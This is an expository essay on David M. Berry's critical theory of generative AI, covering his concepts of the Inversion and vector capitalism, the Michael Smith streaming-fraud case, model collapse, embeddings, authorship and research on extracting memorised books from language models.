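# David M. Berry's critical theory of generative AI and synthetic media

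## Berry's project and the ideas it builds on

David M. Berry is Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex. Since about 2024 he has been developing a critical theory of generative AI, the software that produces text, images, sound and video on request. Critical theory is the tradition, running from Karl Marx through the twentieth-century Frankfurt School, that studies how social arrangements produce domination and make it seem natural. Berry applies it to what he calls computational capitalism, an economy in which software organises production, culture and thought for profit. He mainly argues that synthetic media, meaning anything generative AI produces, change the standards by which people recognise a cultural work as authentic.

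### From software studies to vector theory

Berry came to AI from software studies, which examines software as a social and cultural object. In *The Philosophy of Software* (2011), he treated code as a medium that absorbs and reshapes older media. In *Critical Theory and the Digital* (2014), he applied the Frankfurt School's ideas to computing, starting from the "culture industry", Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer's name for mass-produced entertainment, and moving to what he called computational industries. In *Questions of Digital Power and the Reanimation of Critical Theory*, an interview about that book, Berry and Beer discuss it as a corrective to studies that focus on what appears on screen and neglect the underlying code.

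Berry wrote about machine learning before he wrote about chatbots. In *Prolegomenon to a Media Theory of Machine Learning*, an article for the first issue of the journal *Media Theory*, he borrowed a distinction from Spinoza to separate the active process of training ("compute-computing") from the trained network it produces ("compute-computed"). He set aside the economic and social consequences for lack of space, but his writings on generative AI are largely about them.

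In a project outline for the Normative Orders research centre in Frankfurt in autumn 2024, Berry (2024) proposed to work out what explainability, the capacity to account for a system's outputs, means for critical theory. That October, he complained in *Critical Digital Theory* that critical theorists had been slow to take up computing, and that some media theorists likened language models to human minds without attending to the statistics inside them.

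The main statement, *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025), followed in March 2025. It introduced the Inversion, the point at which machine-generated culture overwhelms human-made culture and the standard of authenticity flips. It also introduced constellational analysis, a method of reading a system's technology, outputs, labour, ownership and social effects together. Berry (2025) proposed the name "probabilistic media" for one subset of synthetic media in *Probabilistic Media and the Inversion*, published the same month.

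In 2026 Berry published a series of essays on his blog, Stunlaw. In February he argued in *Vector Theory* that media scholars need new concepts for systems that compute with long lists of numbers, and he followed it that month with *Generation Vector*, on the social and generational side of the change. In March, *The Vector Medium* described the numerical space in which AI models make text, image and sound comparable, and *What is Vector Space?* looked at the physical limits of that space. In April he revised his idea of the Inversion in *Inversions and Vectors*, saying that the original term had combined three distinct processes. On his university profile, Berry now calls his whole research programme vector theory.

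The Inversion and constellational analysis come from the 2025 article, which was peer reviewed at *AI and Society*. The journal received it in November 2024 and accepted it the following February. The vector medium and the three-part version of the Inversion carry less scholarly weight, because they come from Stunlaw blog essays that are a few months old and that no journal has refereed. Berry himself calls his sketch of vector theory "provisional and incomplete".

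Two books belong to the same project. *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Theory*, for Manchester University Press, was still forthcoming when Berry cited it in April 2026, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026), which MIT Press published in July, is an eight-author study of the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. It draws on source code that had been missing for over fifty years. In a preview of the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) described ELIZA as a sophisticated platform that is now popularly remembered as a simple imitation therapist. Weizenbaum also matters to Berry because he noticed how readily people credited a pattern-matching program with understanding. Berry thinks this tendency has since become a structural feature of culture.

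### Concepts from Marx, Benjamin and Stiegler

Most of Berry's vocabulary is inherited, and he often defines a new term by how far it departs from an old one.

*Ideology*, in the Marxist sense, is a set of ideas that makes an arrangement serving some people's interests look natural or inevitable. *False consciousness* is the condition of people who accept such ideas and so misjudge their own position. The phrase comes from Friedrich Engels, though Berry, like many writers, attributes it to Marx. For example, a courier for a delivery app might pay for the bicycle and repairs, and earn a fee per delivery that the company can change overnight, yet see this as running a small business and blame a bad week on a lack of effort. Critics have long objected that somebody must stand outside the illusion to diagnose it. This objection is harder for Berry to answer because he argues that AI produces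 a "post-consciousness", in which the line between a person's own consciousness and machine-generated culture blurs, and he accepts that the critic's judgement may be affected too.

*Commodity fetishism* is Marx's term for the way relations between people come to look like relations between things. A shopper comparing two shirts sees their prices but not the hours a worker spent sewing each one or the terms on which a factory hired her, and the value appears to belong to the cloth. Marx compared this to religion, where the products of the human brain seem to be "autonomous figures endowed with a life of their own". Berry finds the same pattern in talk of neural networks that "learn" and algorithms that "create". He calls this mathematical romanticism. It combines the prestige of exact calculation with the language of living growth, and it draws attention away from the people and machinery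 that make the system work.

Marx distinguished two ways capital takes over work, *formal* and *real subsumption*. In formal subsumption, a merchant might start paying hand weavers a wage and own the cloth they make, while they keep using the same looms and skills. Because the technique is unchanged, the merchant can get more out of the weavers mainly by lengthening the working day. Real subsumption begins when the owner reorganizes weaving around power looms. The machine then sets the pace, one worker minds several looms, and the old skill loses most of its value.

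Berry has used this pair in two ways. In the 2025 article he compared the move from formal to real subsumption with the move from copying culture to generating it. By February 2026 he was placing both stages within the making of a model, where companies take existing writing from the internet as they find it (formal), then convert it into numerical coordinates that they own (real). The parallel is loose in one respect, because Marx's weavers sold their labour to the merchant, whereas most people whose writing went into the models never worked for an AI company.

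Berry takes the concept of *aura* from Walter Benjamin, the German critic associated with the Frankfurt School. Aura is the authority an artwork has because it exists once, in one place, with a particular history. An altarpiece in the chapel it was painted for has an aura that a postcard of it lacks. Benjamin argued in the 1930s that photography and film were weakening aura. He saw this as a loss but also as politically promising, because reproduced art can reach a mass public. Berry considers AI-generated images a different case because, unlike the postcard, they are not copies of any particular original.

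The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler uses the word *grammatisation* for breaking a continuous human activity into separate units that a technical system can store and repeat. An alphabet does this to speech by cutting a stream of sound into letters that others can copy and recombine. Berry adds print, which does the same to handwriting, and databases, which do it to record-keeping. He then argues that generative AI goes further through what he calls diffusionisation, which dissolves cultural works into statistical patterns and generates new works from them. Whether diffusionisation is a break with grammatisation or a further stage of it depends partly on how the machines work.

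### How language and image models work

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short pieces of text drawn from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places it at a point in a space where nearness reflects learned similarity. Two numbers would locate a point on a map; one OpenAI embedding model that Berry cites uses 1,536. Programmers often measure the closeness of two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them, using cosine similarity:

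cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Directions in the space can also carry information. Berry retells a well-known result from 2013, in which researchers took the embedding for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and found that the nearest word, apart from those three, was "queen".

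In that older kind of system, each word had one fixed position. Current language models start with a fixed position for each token and then revise it in each layer through a mechanism called attention, which updates the token's numbers using information from the tokens around it. "Bank" therefore ends up in different positions in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan.

The numbers that govern all these revisions are the model's *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. To set their values, the training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, measures its error on the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Berry calls the result the *manifold*, meaning the trained model as a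 made and owned object, the geometry fixed in its weights. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough.

The geometry is also coarser than the mathematics suggests. Berry points out in his essay on vector space that bfloat16, a standard training format, stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the range and seven for the precision. This gives two or three significant decimal digits. Engineers accept the lower precision because using fewer bits per number lets more numbers fit in memory.

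To write, the model produces one token at a time. It gives every token in its list a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The weaver sat at the" and only three continuations are possible: "loom" with a score of 2, "table" with 1 and "river" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, "loom" rises to about 87 per cent. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and an early draw affects everything after it. Berry emphasises this, describing generation as a flow "that narrows its own channel as it proceeds".

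Tokenisation is a fairly pure form of grammatisation in Stiegler's sense, because it cuts language into units from a fixed list. This happens at both ends of the process, as Berry acknowledges when he describes the machine as a sandwich, with separate units going in and coming out and continuous geometry in the middle. His case for a break therefore depends on the middle layer.

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, the program takes a picture and mixes in random noise by degrees until nothing recognisable is left. In the standard version the picture at step *t* is a weighted sum,

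*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

where *x*₀ is the original, *ε* is pure noise and *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The model's task is to estimate the noise, so that the program can take it away again. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone and removes a little at a time, steered by the user's written description.

Berry calls this procedure a striking metaphor for the Inversion, since the image is destroyed and then rebuilt synthetically. The metaphor works, but the procedure adds noise only to a copy, and the original file survives. In the 2025 article, Berry also loosely describes large language models as working through diffusion. A few experimental ones do, but the familiar chatbots generate text token by token. In March 2026 he clarified that diffusionisation is a broader cultural process and should not be confused with the technical term.

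After this training, a model can continue text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant. One common remedy is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paid raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score more highly. Berry gives the example of a "dat", a nameless animal halfway between a dog and a cat that an image model can produce as easily as either. He describes raters as ruling out the dat to restore the categories that customers expect. Raters of chatbots more often judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate or harmful, but the example illustrates how people following a company's instructions help decide what a model will readily produce.

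The political side of Berry's work centers on three questions. Who produces culture, and who owns it, when a company can generate it from other people's work? What happens to meaning and authorship when a sentence is calculated from billions of weights? And what can a public still know in common if its members cannot tell which texts and images were made by a person?

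## How machine-generated culture changes production and ownership

### From fake viewers to the Inversion

The idea of the Inversion began with a worry about fake views on YouTube. In 2013, bots posing as viewers accounted for as much of the site's traffic as people did. Some employees feared that its fraud detection would start treating bots as real and people as fake, which they called "an inversion". Berry takes the story from a 2018 *New York Times* report by Michael Keller. The fear makes sense for any filter that learns what normal viewing looks like from the traffic it receives. Once most of that traffic comes from bots, ordinary human behaviour, such as pausing a video and leaving, looks abnormal.

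Berry cites no evidence that the flip happened. The YouTube bots also only watched videos, while his concept is mainly about machines that make things. In the 2025 article he extends the engineers' term from audiences to works, and suggests that people may come to assume a text or picture is computer-generated until somebody proves otherwise.

In April 2026 Berry wrote that this concept had run together three different things, and he gave each a German name from Marx.

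*Umschlag* is a tipping point, where a change in quantity becomes a change in kind. In one of Marx's examples, employers who could no longer legally lengthen the working day made each hour more intense. Berry applies the word to the proportion of synthetic material in circulation, and thinks images and online discourse have arguably tipped already. He also applies it to the shift from digital files to the vector medium. Researchers can at least try to test the first claim by counting synthetic works. It is much harder to say what would show that a medium had not tipped, especially as Berry allows that the shift may already have happened and that the *Umschlag* is the moment when people recognise it.

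*Verkehrung* is a reversal in which the product governs its maker. Marx wrote that "dead labour", the past work stored in machinery, rules the living worker. For Berry, the dead labour is the writing and pictures that companies used to train a model. A designer who used to draw now chooses among the model's outputs, and a writer composes prompts.

*Verwandlung* is a change of form that hides the reversal. Berry compares it to inverting a chord. C–E–G and E–G–C contain the same notes in a different order, and a listener still hears C major, just as a generated ballad still sounds like a ballad. He adds that the "root note" has changed, which is a slip, since inversion changes the lowest note, not the root. The comparison still works if the lowest note stands for the work's origin.

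Berry says that the three depend on one another and do not simply occur in sequence. In practice, though, one can occur without another. An illustrator's job might become choosing among outputs even while generated pictures are a small minority of all pictures, and a website might fill with generated articles that nobody reads, with no change to any writer's work.

### Songs that machines make and play

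Berry's main example of the Inversion is *automimetric production*, his term for closed circuits in which machines both produce and consume content to extract money. Music streaming suits this because each month a platform sets aside part of its revenue and divides it according to each track's share of streams. If the pool is $1 million and people play tracks 250 million times, each play earns 0.4 cents. If a fraudster adds 10 million bot plays, he collects about $38,000, and the rate for everyone falls to about 0.385 cents.

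Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this from 2017 to 2024. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes an email in which he worked out his takings. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 bot listeners on each, and every bot could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock:

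52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

The sums are correct, but they are Smith's own estimate from October 2017, a year before he began streaming AI-generated music. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That works out to more than two million streams a day at about 0.3 cents each, well under the half cent he had assumed.

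Smith turned to AI because he needed more songs, mostly to disguise his fake plays. A billion plays of a single track with no fans would attract attention, so he had to spread them thinly over a huge catalogue. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. The head of an AI music company then supplied thousands of tracks a week, which he called "instant music". Smith generated titles for them such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

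The case fits Berry's description closely, with two differences. First, it took a fair amount of human work, since Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the details of fake listeners. Second, the circuit was not closed, because the money came from real subscribers and would otherwise have gone to other musicians. Berry writes that such circuits generate "real economic value", but Smith's redirected existing money.

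Smith pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, and Smith agreed to return $8 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme had no real impact on artists or songwriters, which is hard to reconcile with royalties coming from a shared pool. The US Attorney said that Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology", although the scheme ran on browser tabs and scripts that played tracks repeatedly. That description is a good example of what Berry calls mathematical romanticism.

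### How much of culture is synthetic

Berry supports the 2025 article with two large numbers, and neither shows as much as he suggests.

Berry cites an estimate that up to 10 per cent of streams in 2021 were artificial. The Centre national de la musique, the French public body for the music sector, used data from Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz to estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of streams in France that year were fake. It could count only the fraud that platforms had detected, so the true figure was probably higher. Both estimates cover fake listening to any music, whether people or machines made it, so neither measures automimetric production, which requires machines both to make the work and to consume it.

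Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service that screens uploads for AI-generated music, come closer to measuring the machine-to-machine circuit. In November 2025 Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34 per cent of its daily uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. The last two figures imply that the circuit accounts for at most about 0.35 per cent of Deezer's streams. The share may be higher on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

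Berry also cites the 1.6 billion fake accounts that Meta removed in early 2022. In the body of the article he treats this as a quarterly rate for the whole year, and infers that synthetic engagement may exceed human interaction. But the number of removals doesn't measure engagement, because a spammer who registers a thousand accounts and loses them within minutes adds a thousand to the total without reaching anyone. For the same quarter, Meta estimated that fake accounts were about 5 per cent of Facebook's monthly active users. That would be roughly 150 million accounts, which is a serious problem but far from a majority.

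Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an AI detector over a sample of English-language web articles and found that AI wrote about half of those published in late 2024. The share then levelled off. However, people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Imperva, a company that sells protection against bots, estimated that automated programs made 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024. That total includes search-engine crawlers and price checkers as well as bots that pose as people.

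By 2025 machines had arguably crossed a threshold in the supply of new web articles and in raw traffic, though not in what people listened to or found through search. The AI share of new music is rising fast; it was only 10 per cent of Deezer's uploads in January 2025. None of these counts shows that the standard of authenticity has reversed. Deezer's practice suggests that it has not. The company labels albums that contain AI-generated tracks and leaves the rest unmarked, which makes sense only while listeners assume that music comes from people.

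### Who owns the medium

Berry's argument about ownership rests on two kinds of subsumption that he finds in the making of a model. Formal subsumption happens when companies scrape the web, and real subsumption happens when they turn the writing into coordinates in their own models. A person who posted a recipe may still hold the copyright in it, but has no claim on the position of "saffron" in a commercial model, even though the recipe contributed slightly to that position.

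Human feedback adds a further step, in which raters rule out the "dat". Berry argues that companies need this step because they cannot sell a model that moves freely between categories, or make it safe, and that they hire raters where labour is cheapest. His argument explains who pays the raters and how little they are paid, but it explains less well why they are needed, since a public library running its own chatbot would also want someone to mark down dangerous answers.

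In *The Vector Medium*, Berry contrasts AI with the earlier digital era, whose basic standards, such as Unicode for text and HTML for web pages, were open to anyone. Companies owned films, cables and software, but nobody owned the ability to represent a film as ones and zeros. With AI, he argues, the representation itself is private property. Companies keep model weights secret or license them, and charge by the token. He concludes that platform capitalism is giving way to "vector capitalism", in which the medium is itself the commodity.

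The contrast is too sharp. MP3, which Berry uses as an example of a digital format, was patented until 2017, and manufacturers paid to use it. But a few programmers wrote a free alternative. Berry says a training run now costs billions of dollars, so the larger change may be in the cost of building an alternative.

Open-weight models are the obvious difficulty for Berry, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, modify and run. In an August industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that startups, universities and public institutions can build on these models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices. In September, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) observed that the best were nearly all Chinese. It cited one estimate that Chinese open models had risen from 4.5 to 63 per cent of business usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to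 many models, in about a year and a half. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

Berry replies that releasing a model's weights distributes the product but not the "means of geometric production". Anyone who downloads the weights still lacks the training data, computing power and expertise to make the next model. He also calls the openness a strategic decision that the model's owners can revoke.

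Companies' recent behaviour supports the point about strategy. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that Meta, whose Llama models are one of Berry's examples, no longer publishes the weights of its newest models, and that Alibaba increasingly keeps its own behind a paid interface. A company can stop supplying new copies, but it cannot recall the ones people already have. On dependence, Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that if open developers have been training on the outputs of closed models, as their rivals allege, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) disputes that open-source generative AI has disrupted the established oligopolies at all.

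Berry's reply is weaker on what users can do. In *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, he argues that people who only prompt a model can read its geometry but cannot change it. That is true of someone typing into ChatGPT, but a university with an open-weight model and some rented hardware can change the geometry for its own purposes by training the model further on, say, a collection of Welsh oral histories. A few developers release more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has also published the training data and code for its OLMo models. Enclosure therefore describes the most expensive models well, but is a less accurate description of cheaper, more open ones.

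### Pasquinelli's labour-based account

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, used the phrase "vector capital" four months before Berry wrote of vector capitalism, but meant something different by it. In *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture at a London conference, Pasquinelli (2025) argued that machines copy the way people have already divided up their work. In the eighteenth century, Gaspard de Prony broke the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps for human calculators. Charles Babbage then designed an engine to carry them out. Pasquinelli thinks AI does the same for work in general, learning how people write emails or describe pictures from the traces of their work, and that these tasks are then sold back by the token.

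Berry starts from the form of embedding, which makes unlike things comparable, as price does in a market, and he thinks this resemblance matters in itself. He describes Pasquinelli's approach as genealogical and his own as structural. They disagree over what a theory of AI should explain. Pasquinelli wants a causal account of why automation develops and takes the form it does. Workers play a large part in his answer, because employers automate where labour is expensive and resists control. In Berry's account, people mostly appear as sources of data or as raters, and it is harder to see how their actions would change the course of the technology.

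Pasquinelli also accounts better for open weights. He treats AI profits as a "differential monopolistic rent", a premium that a company earns for as long as its model captures more knowledge than its rivals' models. A six-month lead that competitors keep eroding fits this description. His attempt to measure vector capital is less convincing. He defines it as the ratio of a model's parameters to the size of its dataset, but engineers can change that ratio when they design a model, and it has no obvious link to wages or profits.

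### Whether AI uses up the culture it needs

Berry and Pasquinelli agree that AI damages something it depends on. Berry calls this the *manifold contradiction*. A model needs a continuing supply of human writing and art, but the companies selling it displace the people who produce them. He gives the contradiction four dimensions (labour, meaning, extraction and a crisis of reproduction) but has yet to develop them. Both writers rely on research into *model collapse* for evidence that the damage reaches the models themselves.

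Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained a successor on that text, and repeated the process. Later generations lost the rarer features of the original data and became repetitive. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much milder.

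Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a word appears in one of every thousand texts, and a model generates a thousand texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, a successor trained only on those texts cannot recover the word.

Shumailov's team discarded most or all of the human text after the first round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding to a 2023 preprint of that work, asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024) what happens if developers keep the human text and add each generation's output to the pile. They trained models of text, molecules and images both ways. Replacing the data made the models worse with each round, while accumulating it kept them stable. They also worked out why in a simple case, linear regression with the same amount of new data each round. If *E* is the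 error after training on real data alone, then after *n* rounds the error is

*E* × *n* when each round replaces the last

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when the data accumulates

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

Accumulation is the more realistic case, because old books and web pages remain when new ones arrive, but synthetic data can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, also from 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically, again for simple regression models, that even a small fixed proportion of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Much therefore depends on how well developers filter the data they add.

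This makes the technical half of the manifold contradiction manageable, at least for companies that kept good archives. Pasquinelli overstated the problem by claiming that model collapse was already making language models' outputs inconsistent, since RedMonk was describing rapid improvement in the Chinese open models in the same period.

Experiments on models cannot settle the separate social claim, because a model might keep improving while fewer people could earn a living by writing or composing. Pasquinelli expects material that people made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to gain value, but payment for it goes to whoever owns the archives. Even if human work becomes more valuable as generated material spreads, this may not help people who write or compose now.

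## What happens to meaning and authorship when text is computed

### Meaning as position

Berry argues that turning a recipe or a novel into coordinates changes what its words mean, as well as who profits from them. A dictionary defines a word by stating what it covers and what it doesn't, whereas a language model has only positions. In *Vector Theory* he writes that the meaning of "justice" in a model is its position relative to "fairness", "law", "equality" and "revenge", so its meaning shifts if those words move. The positions come from the training text, so if most of what people write about Iranians concerns war and sanctions, "Iranian" ends up near those words without any engineer placing it there deliberately.

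Programs usually compare positions by cosine similarity. With only two numbers in each vector, the sums are short:

(3, 4) and (4, 3): (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

(3, 4) and (4, −3): (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

A search program would treat the first pair as nearly the same and the second as unrelated.

In *The Vector Medium*, Berry says that "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would be close together in vector space although the ideas conflict. Roughly, Hegel thought people become free through the institutions of a rational state, and Marx thought those institutions protect the property that keeps workers unfree. The two phrases appear in the same kinds of books, so a high similarity score is plausible, though Berry does not report one. He concludes that the geometry preserves the topic but loses distinctions in the argument.

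But two texts with a high similarity score can still differ in ways a program can detect. Cosine similarity treats (3, 4) and (4, 3) as almost identical, but subtracting the second number from the first gives −1 for one point and 1 for the other. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there are many more directions in which texts can differ. Chatbots can also explain what Marx objected to in Hegel, which suggests that their models retain such differences. Berry's example is a good criticism of search tools that rank texts by a single score, but a weaker one of models that use the whole vector.

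In *What is Vector Space?*, Berry suggests that storing a model's numbers at low precision makes the flattening of meaning worse. He expects "solidarity" to drift towards "compliance", because institutions produce so many documents about compliance, and calls this drift "vector conformism". He admits that the training data matters more than the rounding, and offers no measurements. Someone could test the idea by running the same model at high and low precision and checking which distinctions are lost first.

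Berry also compares embeddings to trade. Alfred Sohn-Rethel, a German economist and critical theorist, held that people learned to think abstractly through exchange, since pricing both a coat and a length of linen means ignoring everything that makes them different. For Berry, an embedding performs the same abstraction without a buyer or a seller. He builds on Impett and Offert's finding, in their book *Vector Media* (2026), that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern deep learning, cited Marx's theory of value in his 1977 doctoral thesis. Hinton proposed probability as a common measure for comparing rival hypotheses about a visual scene. Berry concludes that AI borrowed the logic of the commodity "consciously and explicitly". However, Hinton was scoring hypotheses, not placing words in a space, so his thesis is better evidence for the analogy than for a direct borrowing.

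### The vector medium and its three levels

Digital computing gave all media a common encoding, but a photograph still needed its own formats and software. According to Berry, AI gives media a common meaning. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, places a picture of a cathedral near the word "cathedral" in a shared space, so a program can search pictures with a sentence. Berry calls this space the vector medium. He thinks it dissolves the properties that made each medium distinct, such as composition in a picture or texture in a sound, although he concedes in a note that real image generators are more complicated.

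Berry wants critics to study the medium at three levels, each of which leaves something out. Suppose a village midwife kept notebooks for forty years. If nobody scanned them, they are missing from the *manifold*, the trained model, which contains only what a company found worth collecting. If a company did scan them, her rarer observations might still vanish in training, which favours patterns that help predict the next token. Berry calls this level *theory space*, a term he adapts from physics. If an observation survives, the model may place it beside the textbook advice she was disputing. This loss occurs at the level of *vector space*, the mathematical form.

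The scheme is useful because each loss has a different remedy. Digitising more archives would help with the first but not the other two. However, Berry doesn't always distinguish the three. He gives undigitised oral tradition as an example of what training compresses away, but it was never in the training data.

It is also debatable whether there is one vector medium. Impett and Offert point out that different companies' models have incompatible spaces, so the coordinates of "cathedral" in one are meaningless in another. Berry, who read their book before publication, replies that JPEG and PNG are incompatible too, yet nobody concludes there are two digital media. The models share a set of operations, such as embedding and attention. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) similarly describes embeddings as a common spatial language but denies that they form a unified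 framework.

Berry adds that there may be no "meta-space" from which to compare the rival geometries. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to building one. They trained a program to translate embeddings from one text model's space into another's through a shared intermediate space, without ever showing it the same text in both. It learned partly by translating embeddings into the other space and back, then checking them against the originals. The researchers tested whether it could find each text's counterpart among 8,192 candidates. For models from different families, comparing the raw embeddings did no better than chance, but after translation the correct counterpart ranked first 82 to 100 per cent of the time. On hospital records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy for one pair of models fell to 1 per cent. These results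 strengthen Berry's case for a single medium, at least for text, but weaken his claim that the geometries cannot be compared.

### Authorship after the source dissolves

Berry's argument about authorship starts from *diffusionisation*. When print reproduced handwriting, or a database stored a parish register, readers could still go back to the source. In a model, he says, the source survives only as a statistical residue spread over billions of weights.

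Berry's *Provenance Anxiety*, a blog essay from around the end of 2025, responds to Brian Earp and colleagues, who had imagined a researcher asking a chatbot for light edits and getting back a paragraph that closely follows "Smith (1975)", a work the researcher has never read. Earp's team saw a new ethical problem, because Smith gets no credit. Berry thinks the problem is old, because scholars have always built on half-remembered reading and conversation, and a complete bibliography would be longer than the article. Citation is also used to distribute jobs and status, which is why its breakdown causes such anxiety. Berry draws on Michel Foucault, who treated the author as a device for limiting what a text can mean and deciding who answers for it.

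Berry is right that attribution was never complete, but Smith's complaint still stands, because losing more of it would still be a reason to worry. Berry partly accepts this by proposing a "living provenance", a version history that records how a text developed. He also suggests that authors note any tool responsible for more than 30 per cent of the work and formally declare any above 60 per cent. He does not say what the percentages measure, and they are hard to reconcile with his view that writers may be unable to tell their own ideas from the model's.

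In *Vector Theory*, Berry goes further and argues that the author of a generated text is "the field itself", the whole configuration of weights, rather than the user or the engineers. He calls this stochastic authorship. Because no single weight determines a sentence, he argues, responsibility "dissolves into the field". He describes creation as navigation, in which a writer finds a path to something the model could already compute.

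This argument confuses causing a sentence with being responsible for it. When a bridge falls, investigators know which firm to question, even though no single bolt held it up. Similarly, a company chose the training data and released the model, and a person decided to publish the output. Berry relies on such decisions elsewhere in the essay, when he blames corporations for what their models exclude.

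David Gunkel, a philosopher of communication, reaches a more cheerful conclusion from some of the same theory. His *AI Signals The Death Of The Author* (2025) follows Roland Barthes, the French critic who argued in 1967 that a text's unity lies with its reader. Gunkel says that the author is a modern invention that copyright law made profitable, and that AI text merely exposes the fiction. He calls language models "structuralist machines" because their words refer only to other words, just as a dictionary defines "tree" using other words. Gunkel's *Does Writing have a Future?* makes the same case against logocentrism, a traditional way of thinking about writing.

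Gunkel and Berry agree that a model works with relations among words, but Gunkel thinks meaning appears when somebody reads the output. Position in the model would then be only a cause of meaning. That seems the better account, since the same generated sentence can be a joke to one reader and an insult to another while its position in the model stays the same. Berry is stronger on power. Gunkel finds it liberating that a text has no author behind it, but a patient who follows bad advice in a generated leaflet needs someone to hold responsible. Gunkel also cites a US appeals court decision as confirming that AI text is "literally unauthorized", but that case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author, and the court held only that copyright requires a human author.

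### Recovering books from models

Berry's claim that no original can be fully recovered from a model is false for some famous books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Moving through each book in small steps, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent), so they counted any passage with a probability above 0.1 per cent as memorised.

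Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book. Given just the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated nearly the whole text. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published after the model's training and found nothing close to the threshold for memorisation, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

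Most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the wider collection, and less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta. Berry's account therefore fits *Sandman Slim* much better than Harry Potter. The researchers suspected that models are more likely to memorise popular books because pieces of them recur across the training data. If so, famous works are the most likely to remain recoverable in their original form, while an obscure source such as "Smith (1975)" is lost. The findings also count against Berry's suggestion that low-precision numbers stop a model from memorising, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 in bfloat16, the format he discusses.

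A more dramatic 2026 result is less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that further training could make commercial models reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have leaked the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

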